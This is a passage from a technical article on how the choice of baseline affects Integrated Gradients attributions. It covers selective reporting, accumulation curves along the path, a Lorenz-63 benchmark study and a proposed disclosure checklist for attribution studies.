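Trying more baselines makes a pleasing result more likely. If each baseline has a 20% chance of highlighting the expected region by accident, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of five does so is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Results from different baselines are usually related, so the real figure would differ. A reader who sees only the chosen map can't account for the other baselines that were tried.

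A researcher can make a slanted choice of baseline without intending to mislead. The interactive figures by Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee let readers adjust the amount of blur in the baseline and watch the map change. This is a good way to learn how sensitive a map is to the baseline, but a researcher could adjust the blur in the same way until the map looks right.

Sarpong and Commey consider dependence on the baseline a failure only if researchers don't state which baseline they used, or if they call the result canonical. A researcher could avoid both faults and still give a slanted account by trying ten baselines and reporting only the one they chose after seeing the maps. The remedy is to record the baseline and the reason for it before computing any maps. If the researcher later changes the baseline, they should report the first result alongside the new one.

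### Repeating the explanation with other baselines

The most direct test is to repeat the explanation with several defensible baselines while keeping the model, features and path fixed. Each run needs enough steps to converge, so that numerical errors don't look like an effect of the baseline.

Suppose a credit model adds points for four features. We explain one applicant's score relative to the average applicant and to one whom the lender narrowly approved:

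| Feature | Attribution from the average applicant | Attribution from the approved applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Income | +12 | −4 |
| Debts | −9 | −10 |
| Credit history | +5 | +3 |
| Missed payments | −2 | −1 |
| Total | +6 | −12 |

The two rankings by absolute size are the same except that income and debts swap places. Their Kendall's tau is 0.67, which suggests fair agreement, but income has gone from the largest advantage to a disadvantage. A report should therefore include the rank agreement, the sign changes, and whether any sign change affects the most important features.

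Sarpong and Commey, citing the study by Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, write that zero and average baselines can give most features opposite signs. But the maps in that study show absolute values, so readers can't use them to confirm the claim.

Explanations can disagree and still be correct. Both signs for income can be right because, as with the four climate maps, each baseline gives a different comparison. Disagreement is more worrying when the baselines are supposed to mean the same thing. If black and random noise both represent "no object" but give very different attributions, "no object" is too vague to determine a single explanation.

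Agreement among baselines also has limits. If every baseline has the same value as the input for some feature, that feature always gets zero attribution. The baselines should therefore differ in the features that matter to the user's question. A user can test the path in a similar way, by keeping the baseline fixed and trying another path.

### Following the attribution along the path

Users can also plot how much attribution each feature has accumulated by each point on the path. For feature i, the amount accumulated by time t is

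Aᵢ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ ∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(s)) · dγᵢ/ds ds

The sum of these amounts over all features is F(γ(t)) − F(x'), the change in output so far. The total curve can therefore be computed from the model's outputs alone. The separate curves show where along the path each feature's attribution accumulates.

Sarpong and Commey illustrate saturation with the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The feature's final attribution is 0.993, of which 64% accumulates in the first fifth of the path and 92% in the first half. If the path ran from a black image to a photograph, the images in the first fifth would have at most 20% of the photograph's brightness. An explanation that accumulated this way would depend mostly on how the network responds to very dark images.

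The curve also shows how the attribution changes when the baseline moves along the same line. Moving the baseline from 0 to 0.5 lowers the attribution from 0.993 to 0.075, because the new path leaves out the steep first half.

The separate curves can also show one pixel's attribution continuing to rise and another's continuing to fall while the total stays flat. Kapishnikov and colleagues consider these cancelling contributions noise.

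However, an early rise does not prove distortion, because the network may recognise the object in a dark image for the same reasons as in the original. The plot shows which part of the path the credit comes from, but the user still has to judge whether the network's behaviour there is relevant.

### Systems with known drivers

In most applications nobody knows the correct explanation. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying a system whose equations they know, as Higgs and colleagues did with Lorenz-63. Their network took the system's three variables and predicted their values 0.25 time units later. Its forecasts were almost perfect, with an R² of 0.9999 and a typical error of 0.67%.

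They compared seven explanation methods with references calculated from the system's exact slopes. The references used three types of formula: the slopes alone, the slopes times the current state, and the slopes integrated from a baseline, as in IG. The comparison covered 500 states, with nine numbers per state, one for each pairing of the three inputs with the three outputs.

Higgs and colleagues compared methods with references built for different types of formula. The signs agreed in 90% to 100% of cases when the reference was built for the method's own type, and in 65% to 76% when it was built for another. The sizes of the attributions distinguished the formulas much better. Their correlation was 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference (excluding one method that ignores negative contributions) but only 0.19 to 0.33 with the others. Agreement on signs alone is therefore weak evidence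 that two explanations measure the same thing.

The study also shows that good forecasts don't guarantee good explanations. For six of the seven methods, explanations were closest to the matching reference where the system amplified disturbances much more in one direction than in others. The rank correlation between this imbalance and the explanation's error ranged from −0.46 to −0.80. The network's forecast error had a weak positive correlation with the same imbalance (0.23).

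Higgs and colleagues offer a plausible reason. Small errors don't grow quickly in the calmer parts of the system, so a network can forecast well there even if its slopes are wrong. Forecasting is harder in the unstable region between the two lobes, but the network's slopes followed the true ones more closely there. A test of forecast accuracy would therefore mislead readers about where the explanations are most reliable.

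Even complete knowledge of the system doesn't determine which baseline to use. The reference for IG uses the IG formula, so it needs a baseline too, and the Lorenz equations don't supply one. A close match with the reference shows that the network's slopes resemble the system's along the path, but not that the average state, which the study used as IG's baseline, was the right comparison.

Planting a known clue tests the baseline more directly. For text models, Sarpong and Commey describe a procedure in which Bastings and colleagues insert words that reveal the answer, confirm that the trained model uses them, and check whether the explanation ranks them highly. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee used altered digits in which the brightness of one corner encodes the answer, and these allow the same test for images.

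For digit y, the study set the corner's brightness to 255 · y/9, where 0 is black and 255 is white, so the corner is black for the digit 0 and white for the digit 9. A black baseline must therefore give the corner zero attribution for every 0, even though the network relies on it, and a white baseline must do so for every 9. Testing only one digit could miss this. A baseline that passes for all ten digits can reveal this clue, but it might still miss another clue whose values match its own.

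### What to disclose

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten things that a study should report about its attributions. They offer it as a proposal, not an established standard, and illustrate it with IG on an image classifier:

| What to report | Their example |
|---|---|
| Model and output | ResNet-50, raw score of the predicted class |
| Features and display | Individual pixels |
| Baseline | The image with a Gaussian blur of 30 pixels |
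| Meaning of a missing feature | Its value in the single baseline |
| Path and number of steps | Straight line, 200 steps |
| Properties satisfied | Completeness, linearity, symmetry and the other basic properties |
| Approximation error | Below 1%, compared with 2,000 steps |
| Sanity check | Passed with randomised weights |
| Faithfulness and stability | Insertion score of 0.74; maximum sensitivity of 0.18 |
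| Known problems | Saturation, unrealistic images on the path |

Maximum sensitivity is the largest change in the attributions when the input moves by a small amount, here up to 0.02. It does not measure how much the attributions change when the baseline changes.

Another researcher could reproduce much of the calculation from this information, but couldn't judge whether the baseline slants the result. The example gives no reason for choosing the blurred image and no result from another baseline. It also doesn't specify the starting image for the insertion test. If that image was blurred too, the score of 0.74 may be biased in the explanation's favour.

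The checklist would be more useful for detecting a slanted choice if it also required researchers to report the output at the baseline, why and when they chose it, the results from at least one alternative, and the filler used in any removal or insertion test. For the bird photograph, the main disclosure could read: "Black and white images both score 0. Compared with black, the head adds 8 points and the wings subtract 1; compared with white, the head subtracts 2 and the wings add 9. We chose black before computing the attributions because the photographs were taken against a black background."
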